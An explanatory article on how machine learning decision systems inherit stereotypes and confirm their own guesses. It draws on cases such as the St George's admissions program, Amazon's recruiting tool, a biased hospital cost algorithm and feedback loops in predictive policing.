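# Confirmation Bias and Inherited Stereotypes in Machine Learning Systems That Make Decisions

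## What do confirmation bias and stereotyping mean in a system that learns from data?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use machine learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a visit from an inspector. A machine learning system is a computer program that takes its rules from past cases instead of having them written by hand. Its developers supply records of those cases, and a training procedure finds patterns in them.

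A system that learns from data can pick up a stereotype, which is a link between a group and a trait, and apply it to individuals. It can also show confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, uses that term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs. The two faults make each other worse because the system's first guess comes from the stereotype, and confirmation bias then makes that guess harder to correct.

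### How a model learns from past cases

A loan office might train a model on the files of 10,000 former borrowers. Each file contains features, such as income, years in the current job, postcode and missed payments. It also contains a label, which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict, here "repaid" or "defaulted". Training adjusts thousands of numerical weights inside the model until its outputs for these files match the labels as closely as possible.

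When a new applicant arrives, the model uses the applicant's features to make a prediction, say an 83% chance of repayment. The office then uses a threshold to turn that prediction into a decision. This applicant gets the loan if the office approves everyone above 80%, but not if it raises the threshold to 85%. The threshold is a policy choice that the data doesn't determine.

A label may not measure exactly what the decision-maker cares about. "Repaid" comes close for a lender, but no employer has a direct measurement of "good employee", so employers use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another, such as a manager's rating. Labels can also be selective, because the office learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

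Developers first train a language model, by contrast, on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, a fragment of a word at a time. Further training, called post-training, then turns the text predictor into an assistant and changes what it will say about groups of people. Emory and Grossman (2026) point out in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* that the tilt towards probable output makes these systems useful, since a model that rated all words equally likely would produce gibberish. A loan office can ask such a model for a recommendation on an application without supplying any old files. The model's associations then come from the general text and the post-training, and it answers in words, often with reasons. It can also work on a case in several steps, requesting documents or running searches before it concludes.

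### Wason's number puzzle

The best-known demonstration of confirmation bias in people is a puzzle from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the triple followed a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and learned after each one whether it fit. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

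The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right the first time they announced a rule. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule.

One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard "yes" each time, and announced that the rule was to add two. The actual rule was that the numbers increase, so no triple that goes up by two could have gotten a "no". To expose the error, she needed a triple that broke her rule but still increased, such as 2-4-7. A triple like 6-4-2 would not have helped, because it would get a "no" under her rule too. Her next three announcements were all variations on evenly spaced numbers, and she reached the right answer on the fifth.

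Wason also counted how often students tried triples that clashed with the reasons they had given so far. The ratio of clashing to fitting triples averaged 1.79 among the six students whose first announcement was correct and 0.24 among the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. The successful students had tried eight triples on average, and the others fewer than four. In more than half of cases, students who had just learned that their rule was wrong still tried another triple that fitted it.

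This is a small experiment, and Wason designed its puzzle to mislead people who test only what they expect to work. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that psychologists had drawn too broad a lesson from it. They used the term "positive test strategy" for the students' habit of testing a hypothesis on cases where they expect it to hold. The habit fails in Wason's puzzle because every triple that fits the typical guess ("goes up by two") also fits the true rule ("goes up"). If the true rule were "consecutive even numbers", a student who guessed "goes up by two" and tried 1-3-5 would get a "no" straight away, while triples that break the guess would never reveal the error.

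Klayman and Ha went on to ask which sort of test is more likely to turn up a mistake when nobody knows how the guess and the truth overlap. The answer depends on the base rate, the share of cases that really have the property. Call it *p*, and assume that the guess picks out about the right number of cases, so that it also covers a share *p*. Wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions must then be equal in number:

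*p* × (error rate among cases picked) = (1 − *p*) × (error rate among cases left out)

If one case in ten has the property, the error rate is nine times higher among the cases where the hypothesis predicts it than among the rest. Checking where the hypothesis predicts the property is then the efficient way to find out that it is wrong. Klayman and Ha thought that most real questions, such as who has a rare disease, are like this.

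A lender often sees only some of its mistakes, because it learns whether approved borrowers repay but not whether refused applicants would have. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 800. If 80 of the approved borrowers default, then 80 of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid. The lender is wrong about 10% of the people it accepts and 40% of the people it rejects, but it can measure only the first error rate.

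### Two ways for a machine to confirm its own guess

Klayman and Ha illustrated this predicament with a university admissions panel, a case they borrowed from the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth. The panel can follow the students it admits and see which of them fail. It could discover which rejected candidates would have succeeded only by admitting people it expects to do badly, which would lower the average quality of the intake if its judgement is any good. Tracking the rejected candidates elsewhere would not settle the matter, because the rejection itself affects how they fare. The panel therefore learns about only one kind of mistake, and it tends to respond by making its criteria stricter.

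When a model takes the panel's place, the result is confirmation through selection. The loan office's model refuses most applicants from one district. When the office retrains it a year later on the loans the office granted, the new files contain almost nothing that could contradict the refusals. This is one kind of feedback loop, a process in which a system's decisions affect the data it later learns from. It requires no psychology, because the fault lies in which files reach the model. Even a model that weighs every file it receives correctly may never recover from a bad start.

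Confirmation through reasoning happens within a single case, without retraining. A language model might classify an application as risky after the first page, then request only documents that could support that view and discount a good reference. People do something similar in interviews. In studies by the psychologist Mark Snyder and colleagues, which Klayman and Ha reviewed, people who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert often chose questions such as what the stranger would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer that question in much the same way, so the answer does little to distinguish them. Klayman and Ha attributed the error to the choice of an uninformative question, not to the interest in extrovert behaviour. A loan assistant that asks an applicant to describe past money troubles would make the same mistake, because nearly everyone can describe some.

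Researchers have begun testing whether language models really reason like this by giving them versions of Wason's puzzle. The distinction already matters when choosing a remedy. Confirmation through selection calls for exploration, which means deciding some cases against the current best guess to learn whether the guess is right. A lender can explore by granting a few experimental loans, but this won't correct an assistant that misreads applicants' files. Even if the assistant read every file fairly, the lender still wouldn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

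### Three things that people call a stereotype

Suppose the loan office's model gives lower scores to applicants from Eastside, a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, than to applicants from Westside. This gap could have arisen in at least three ways.

In one case, the records are false. For years the loan officers excused late payments from Westside borrowers as oversights but recorded identical ones from Eastside borrowers as defaults, so borrowers who behaved alike have different labels. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, classes this as injustice that affects accuracy, and gives the example of managers who rate women below men for equally good work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats it as measurement error that affects one group more than another. To make the system both more accurate and fairer, the office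 should correct the labels against the payment ledger or choose a label that depends less on an officer's discretion.

Suppose instead that the labels are correct, and 12% of Eastside borrowers did default, against 6% in Westside. The problem arises when the office applies the Eastside average to an applicant from there who has never missed a payment in ten years. Relabelling the data would not help, so the obvious response is to learn more about the applicant, which would make the prediction depend less on the district.

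That response has a limit, because a prediction from ten years of payments is also a generalisation, about people with ten years of good payments. Anyone who wants predictions has to accept some generalising. The philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia disagree about what follows. Some would rule out inferences from certain groups altogether, some ask only for finer detail, and some hold that equality occasionally means ignoring real differences, as airports do when they screen every passenger's bag. Hellman explains that American law forbids decision-makers in most instances to use race or sex as a stand-in for something else, even where the correlation is real.

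The hardest case is one in which the difference is real, applies to the individual, and exists because someone wronged him. Hellman imagines a man named Darnell, who earns less because employers reject him for having a Black-sounding name. A lender that relies on income will therefore rate him lower. If the lender uses credit history, health and marital status instead, Hellman argues that discrimination may well have damaged all of these too. More data about Darnell will not help him, because the data are already accurate.

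Hellman argues that a lender has a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice by basing a decision on its effects and so making the harm worse. She treats this as one reason among others, and concedes that it may change the decision only for applicants just below the cutoff. The main dispute is whether a lender bears any responsibility for a disadvantage that other people caused. A lender can reply that it did Darnell no wrong by estimating his income correctly, and that a loan he cannot repay would hurt him too. Hellman answers this objection for an employer in the same position, arguing that whoever picks the criteria knows the background conditions in which they apply. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much extra risk a lender should take on. Hellman also recognizes that a firm acting alone may lose out to less scrupulous competitors, and for a parallel case in insurance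 she suggests that legislation may be necessary.

An office's files will probably contain both false defaults and real ones, and the training procedure cannot separate them because they look identical in a column of labels. Somebody has to check the ledger to find out how the difference arose.

### Error, unfairness and the selection-rate gap

The word "bias" has two meanings that are easily confused. In statistics it means a systematic distortion, as opposed to random errors that balance out on average, while in law and ordinary speech it means unfair treatment. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes both the statistical and the legal sense. A model that overstates everybody's risk of default by three percentage points is biased in the statistical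 sense, but it need not favour any group over another.

Emory and Grossman distinguish discriminatory bias from statistical bias for most of their article, but they also write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. Darnell's case counts against that claim, because he still has a complaint even though the lender has his income right and may have his risk right. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, lists "unjust" and "inaccurate" outcomes separately, which is safer.

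An error can also raise a question of fairness even when no prejudice caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model whose training data happens to include several people named Jamila who defaulted on loans, so it gives the next applicant named Jamila a lower score because of her name. If the pattern is due to chance, one bank's mistake may just be bad luck for her, but if every lender trains on the same data, she cannot borrow anywhere.

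The selection-rate gap, a simple first check for unfair treatment, is the difference between two groups in the share given the favourable decision. If the office approves 450 of 600 Westside applicants (75%) and 220 of 400 Eastside applicants (55%), the gap is 20 percentage points. Calculating it does not require knowing who would have repaid, so it can be done despite selective labels. The measure also resembles the legal idea of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can discriminate through its unequal effects. But any of the three histories above could produce a 20-point gap, and an office could have no gap even if it chose carefully among Westside applicants and drew lots among Eastside applicants.

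## How do old prejudices get from the records into a model?

Training fits a model to its labels, so any prejudice in the labels carries over into its predictions. Prejudice can also enter through features that reveal which group a person belongs to, and through gaps and errors in some groups' records.

### Labels that record past human judgements

In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to do the first sorting of applicants, hoping to save work and make selection more consistent. *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), recounts how Franglen studied the way staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection.

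The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

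Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already there. The high correlation measured how closely the program copied the panel, including its prejudice, although it looked like a sign of quality. St George's was not an especially hostile place. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at the Westminster medical school, so selectors elsewhere may well have done the same or worse without leaving a program that anyone could inspect. Many of the staff at St George's did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias.

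Franglen fitted the program by hand, but Amazon's engineers had much the same problem when they used machine learning, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and to graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

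Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates by sex in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

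Dastin attributes the bias to most of the résumés coming from men, but that can't be the whole explanation. If Amazon had hired men and women at the same rate, the word "women's" would have been useless for predicting who got hired, however few women applied. More likely the labels favoured men, or the models scored applicants higher for resembling the typical past applicant. Dastin does not specify what outcome the models had to predict, so the case is weaker evidence about how bias enters a model than readers might assume from its fame.

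Developers still train models on labels of this kind. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) says that when the true outcome has not been measured, models are commonly trained to predict past hiring decisions or evaluators' ratings, and shows that these models can inherit and even amplify bias. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the introduction to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, give the example of essay-marking software, which learns to match human graders and so also reproduces any prejudice they have about how certain students write. More objective measures can also reflect prejudice. An employer could replace managers' ratings of sales staff with the number of sales closed, but customers' prejudices can affect who closes a sale.

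### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can mislead even when it doesn't record anyone's opinion. The best-documented case comes from American hospitals. Many run programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and label of one of the most widely used products, along with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile.

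The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted costs, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

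The score failed as a measure of need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients than among white patients with the same score.

The two results fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. Less of Black patients' costs came from surgery and specialist care, and more came from emergency visits and dialysis. Even a model that predicted cost perfectly would have ranked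 Black patients below equally ill white patients.

To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

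| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, but that group accounted for less of the hospital's spending. This drawback matters much less to a program meant to manage illness than to an insurer that wants to save money. The 46.5% figure is best read as a measure of the problem, not a target, because the simulation used hindsight about who turned out to be ill.

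The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with one that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the features or the training method.

Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* (2019) reported that, within days of the study's publication, New York officials told Optum, the company behind the software, to stop using it or produce evidence against the study. *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* (Morse, 2019) reported that Optum called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. That is a fair point about the final decisions, but it does not refute the finding about the score.

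Checking for this error now requires less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examined the health-cost case with a diagnostic tool called AEquity, which could identify the less biased label using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

Replacing costs with diagnoses does not solve the problem, because a count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has found. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) examines the formulas that set how much the US government pays private insurers for each member of its health scheme for older people. These formulas rely heavily on diagnoses. If doctors miss more illness among ethnic minorities, the formulas will predict too little spending for them, and researchers who use the same diagnoses will underestimate the disparity.

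Whether a proxy is good enough can depend on local conditions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that alerts officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to people at risk of homelessness. Its label is the use of homelessness services, which misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. The large majority of homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, particularly in winter, so the developers chose a twelve-month window, which always includes the cold months. The same label would work worse in a warmer place, where more homeless people never go to a shelter.

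American courts use risk scores such as COMPAS to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, but the records show only whom the police arrested again. Suppose that 20% of the people released in each of two districts reoffend, and that the police catch half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%, and a model that predicts rearrest accurately will rate people from the first district as twice as dangerous. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) objects to COMPAS on these grounds, although the score predicts rearrest equally well for Black and white defendants.

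Ordinary fairness checks won't catch this, because they compare groups on the same faulty label. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's scores predict the intended outcome better than they predict something they shouldn't measure, such as a sensitive attribute. Failing this test suggests that the developers have set the wrong problem, even if the model does well on fairness measures, though passing it does not prove that the label is right.

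### Why deleting the group column fails

Neither the St George's application form nor the hospital software included race, but both systems still disadvantaged ethnic minorities. Other features usually carry much of the same information. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address often makes it easy to predict someone's race. Developers can't delete every feature that correlates with a group, because some are relevant to the decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the age at which people start programming correlates with gender, but years of practice are also relevant to a programming job.

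A small example shows how much damage one leftover feature can do. Take two groups, A and B, with 1,000 equally able applicants in each. Loan officers used to approve 60% of A and 40% of B. The new model doesn't see the group, only whether an applicant lives in North or South. Of group A, 80% live in North, and of group B, 80% live in South. The officers paid no attention to neighbourhood as such, so the past approval rates were:

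North: (800 × 60%) + (200 × 40%) = 560 out of 1,000, or 56%

South: (200 × 60%) + (800 × 40%) = 440 out of 1,000, or 44%

The model learns these two rates and uses them as its scores. If the office approves everyone who scores above 50%, it accepts everyone from North and nobody from South, which means it accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the two groups' selection rates was 20 percentage points under the officers and is 60 under the model.

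This is bias amplification, in which a system's decisions show a larger gap between groups than the records it learned from. Here the cut-off causes it by turning a difference of only 12 points between the two scores into a yes for one neighbourhood and a no for the other. The size of the original prejudice hardly matters. If the officers had approved 51% of A and 49% of B, the scores would have been 50.6% and 49.4%, and the same cut-off would still have produced a 60-point gap, because that gap depends only on how closely neighbourhood tracks group.

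Deleting the group column did prevent an even larger gap in approval rates. With the column, the model would have scored A at 60% and B at 40%, and the office would have approved all of A and none of B. But the office still tripled its original gap after removing the feature that seemed to be the problem. An accuracy check would not reveal this, because the new rule agrees with 56% of the old decisions, the most that any rule using neighbourhood alone can match.

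Amplification requires a cut-off that falls between the two scores. With a cut-off of 40%, the office would approve everyone, and the gap would disappear. If the office instead held a lottery, using each applicant's score as their chance of approval, it would accept 56% of applicants from North and 44% from South. It would then approve 53.6% of A and 46.4% of B, a gap of 7.2 points, which is smaller than the officers' own. However, a lottery can give different answers to applicants with identical files.

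Better features can prevent it too. Suppose the officers had ranked applicants by ability and taken the top 60% of group A but only the top 40% of group B. A model given an accurate test score as well as the neighbourhood will accept everyone in the top 40% and refuse everyone in the bottom 40%, because the officers treated the two groups alike there. Neighbourhood makes a difference only in the middle fifth, where the model accepts North and refuses South. The office then approves 56% of A and 44% of B, a gap of 12 points. If the model had only the test score, it would treat equally able applicants equally, and there would be no gap.

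So deleting a feature can sometimes make a model better at predicting what the office cares about. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites the same argument about arrests. Living in a heavily policed neighbourhood makes someone more likely to be arrested again, but not more likely to commit a crime, and a model that ignores the neighbourhood avoids confusing the two. But the developer must already know that the label is wrong, and in which direction. The model will look worse without the feature when it is tested against that label.

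Deleting the group column also removes the information the office needs to calculate a selection-rate gap. After the St George's inquiry, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national application form. Lowry and Macpherson observed that the share of minority students at a medical school means little without knowing their share among applicants.

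### Groups with few or poor records

Even with accurate labels, a model can work badly for a minority because it has seen too few examples from that group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan illustrate this with software that detects fake accounts. A rare name is a reason for suspicion in cultures where most people share a small set of names, but a common name is more suspicious in cultures where unique names are normal. If people from the second kind of culture make up only a small share of the records, the model will learn the rule that suits everyone else.

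A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a minority. A model that is wrong about 30 of 950 majority applicants and 20 of 50 minority applicants has an overall error rate of 5%, but it is wrong about 40% of the minority applicants.

Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, explain that gaps in the data are rarely random, because people with less access to services and technology leave fewer traces. They cite a 2020 study of five American metropolitan areas that found commercial speech-recognition systems made about twice as many word errors for Black speakers. They also warn against assuming that such results hold for Black people in other countries, where the relevant factor may be accent, dialect or income.

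More recordings of under-represented speakers could improve a speech system, but more data does not help when the measurements themselves are inaccurate. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Their accuracy varies with skin characteristics, which has produced systematic racial bias in the readings. Once a reading is in the health record, it looks like any other number, and more readings from the same devices would repeat the error.

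Developers could find many of these failures by reporting results separately for each group, but they often don't. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026) cites a review of 84 studies of software that supports surgical decisions. Only five of those studies analyzed equity at all.

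## How do a system's decisions produce data that seem to confirm them?

The faults described so far are in the records before training begins, but once a system is in use, its own decisions help determine which records are added. Researchers have studied this effect in most detail in predictive policing. The software uses past crime records to estimate where crime is likely, the police send patrols there, and the crimes those patrols find are added to the records used for the next estimate. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, summed up the result as "selection bias meets confirmation bias".

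### Recorded crimes as balls in an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this process to a model simple enough to solve. A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer patrols A.

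In this idealized model, officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, so they treat neither area more harshly than the other. The goal is to send patrols to each area in proportion to its crime.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in either area, and 70 of the 100 balls in the urn are red. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer spends about 700 in A and finds 70 crimes, and about 300 in B and finds 30. The new records split 70 to 30, just like the old ones. If the urn had started with 20 red balls, the new records would have split 20 to 80. On average, any starting belief produces data that agree with it. A police chief who checked the forecast against the following year's records would conclude that it was accurate.

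Chance can still move the proportions, especially early on, when a few balls make a large difference. With equal crime rates, Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution, written Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The probability of a long-run share *x* is proportional to

*x*^(n_A − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(n_B − 1)

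The crime rate does not appear in this formula and affects only how fast the urn fills. The average of the distribution is the starting share, n_A / (n_A + n_B), and the spread around it narrows as the starting number of balls grows. With one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the numbers of past incidents in two areas of Oakland, California, the average is 61.6% and the standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points. If crime were equally common in those two areas, the first would keep getting about 62% of the patrols when it should get 50%. A long history of records makes this error harder to correct, although a developer would normally consider it an advantage.

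If the crime rates differ, the urn drifts away from its starting point. Say patrols find crime on 10% of days in A and 11% in B, so that B should get 52.4% of the patrols. The odds that the next ball added is black are always 1.1 times the current odds of drawing black. When B has 50% of the balls, it gets 52.4% of the new ones. When it has 60%, it gets 62.3%, and when it has 90%, it gets 90.8%. B's share keeps rising because its share of the new balls is always slightly larger than its current share. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B, however the urn started.

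However, with 100 balls of each colour at the start and one patrol a day, the same equations imply that B's share would take more than 350 years to reach 60%. For areas with nearly equal crime, the practical danger is that patrols keep following the historical records. The runaway is a realistic threat when crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records, which gives each new crime more weight.

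### The Oakland simulations

To test a real algorithm, Lum and Isaac needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining the 2011 national survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times more common in the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and poor, than in the rest of the city.

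Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American predictive policing vendors, on Oakland's drug crime records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated rates of drug use were about equal. This result shows only that the algorithm reproduced the pattern in the records. It involves no feedback, because no police patrolled based on the predictions and no new records were added.

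They studied feedback in a separate run. Wherever the algorithm sent the police, they added 20% to the crimes observed and fed the additions into the next day's forecast. The algorithm became increasingly confident that most crime was in the areas it had already picked. Because the 20% was an assumption, the run shows how extra crime found by patrols would affect the forecasts, but it doesn't measure how much extra crime real patrols find.

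PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. A representative told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that the company excluded drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied, in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that they had chosen drug crime because they could compare the records with a survey, and that the argument applied to any records that cover some places better than others. Lum also answered the criticism that people do not always take drugs at home, noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors. The feedback result did not depend on knowing where drug users were.

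Ensign and colleagues used the same data to fill their urn. They started with 609 and 379 balls for the two areas with the most recorded incidents, and estimated that 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents occurred there each day. The busier area should therefore have received 56.7% of the patrols. To imitate the software's limited memory, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, the simulated patrols all ended up going to the busier area. The same happened when they paired that area with a randomly chosen one that had only seven recorded incidents, where estimated drug use was still almost two-thirds as high.

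### Reports from residents, and a repair

Police records also include crimes that residents report, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added these to their urn model and gave them the same weight as crimes that officers discover. By their formula, the long-run share of the busier Oakland area was then about 60%, three points above the correct figure, compared with 100% when the model included only discovered crimes.

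This result partly supports PredPol's defence. A forecast of car thefts can draw on reports from victims, who have a reason to call the police wherever they live, while officers mostly find drug possession by looking for it. But the simulation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. Lum and Isaac point out that reporting varies with how much a community trusts its police.

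Ensign and colleagues also proposed a fix that changes only the data the forecasting software receives. When an officer discovers a crime, the system discards the record with a probability equal to that area's share of the patrols. The table shows the effect over 1,000 patrols when the urn sends 90% of them to A, and patrols find crime on 10% of days in A and 11% in B.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
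| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 11 |
| Share of records discarded | 90% | 10% |
| Records kept, on average | 9 | 9.9 |

The remaining records are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the true crime rates, so the urn now moves towards the right answer. Keeping all the records but giving less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas would have the same effect and waste less data. Survey statisticians weight responses this way when some people were more likely to be interviewed than others. Reports from residents do not need this correction because patrols did not produce them.

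Ensign and colleagues tested the repair on PredPol's algorithm by running 300 simulations of a year each. The forecasts fluctuated wildly without the repair and did not settle at the correct ratio, whereas with it they were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

The repair works only if every area always has some chance of a visit. The urn model meets this requirement because its officer chooses at random. A department that sends patrols only to the top-ranked areas makes no discoveries elsewhere, and reweighting cannot make up for records that do not exist. Such a department would need to explore by sending some patrols to other areas.

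The repair also assumes that discovered and reported crimes track true crime. Suppose crime is equally common in A and B, but officers record every offence they see in A and only half of those they see in B. With the patrols split 90 to 10, they would record 90 crimes in A and 5 in B, and the repair would keep 9 and 4.5. In the urn model, two-thirds of the patrols would eventually go to A. The repair corrects for where officers go but not for this difference in recording, which is a fault in the labels. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might stop working if the assumption doesn't hold.

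### What happens outside the simulations

Much less evidence comes from police forces that used the software. The Markup (2021), a news organization that investigated PredPol, noted that Lum and Isaac's study did not include any predictions the company had made for a client. It also described research by PredPol's founders, who used data from Los Angeles and found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the hotspots. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts it replaced, but it does not show that either was fair. If both used the same skewed records, we would expect similar results.

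*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites The Markup's finding that the software often made far more predictions, sometimes orders of magnitude more, for neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. The finding concerns real forecasts, but old records alone could produce a large gap. To detect a loop, researchers would have to follow a system through several rounds of patrols and retraining and compare its forecasts with a measure of crime that the patrols did not influence, which none of these investigations did.

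The same 2026 study lists a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example, and names feedback loops and over-policing among the risks of mapping hotspots. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested three systems on real crime data from Baltimore. Racial gaps in police attention grew over time in most scenarios, but not when a change in where crimes occurred or were discovered drew police to other neighbourhoods. Amplification could subside temporarily and then return, and the systems differed in how they responded. The steady runaway in the urn model is therefore a poor guide to month-to-month changes in a real city, although the underlying tendency persists in more realistic conditions.

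Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from what people searched for, is a clearer case of a system contaminating its own data. Lum and Isaac write that it consistently predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014, and that many people blame changes to Google's recommendation systems, which had begun to suggest flu-related searches to users who did not have flu. People noticed the error because others were counting flu cases, but nobody keeps a comparable count of drug offences.

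### Loops that change something other than the records

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes are recorded but not how much crime there is. Other decisions also change the people they concern. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops by the part of the process that a decision changes.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
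|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | A group with few college places stops applying |
| Individual | The person | Recommended articles shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | How the person looks in the data | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from approved borrowers |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

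Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. A lender's refusal may keep the applicant's case out of the training data, hold down their credit score and discourage their neighbours from applying. People may also respond strategically to a decision rule. A student might meet an admission rule by learning the subject, or only by practising the test, which changes the data without improving the student's knowledge of the subject.

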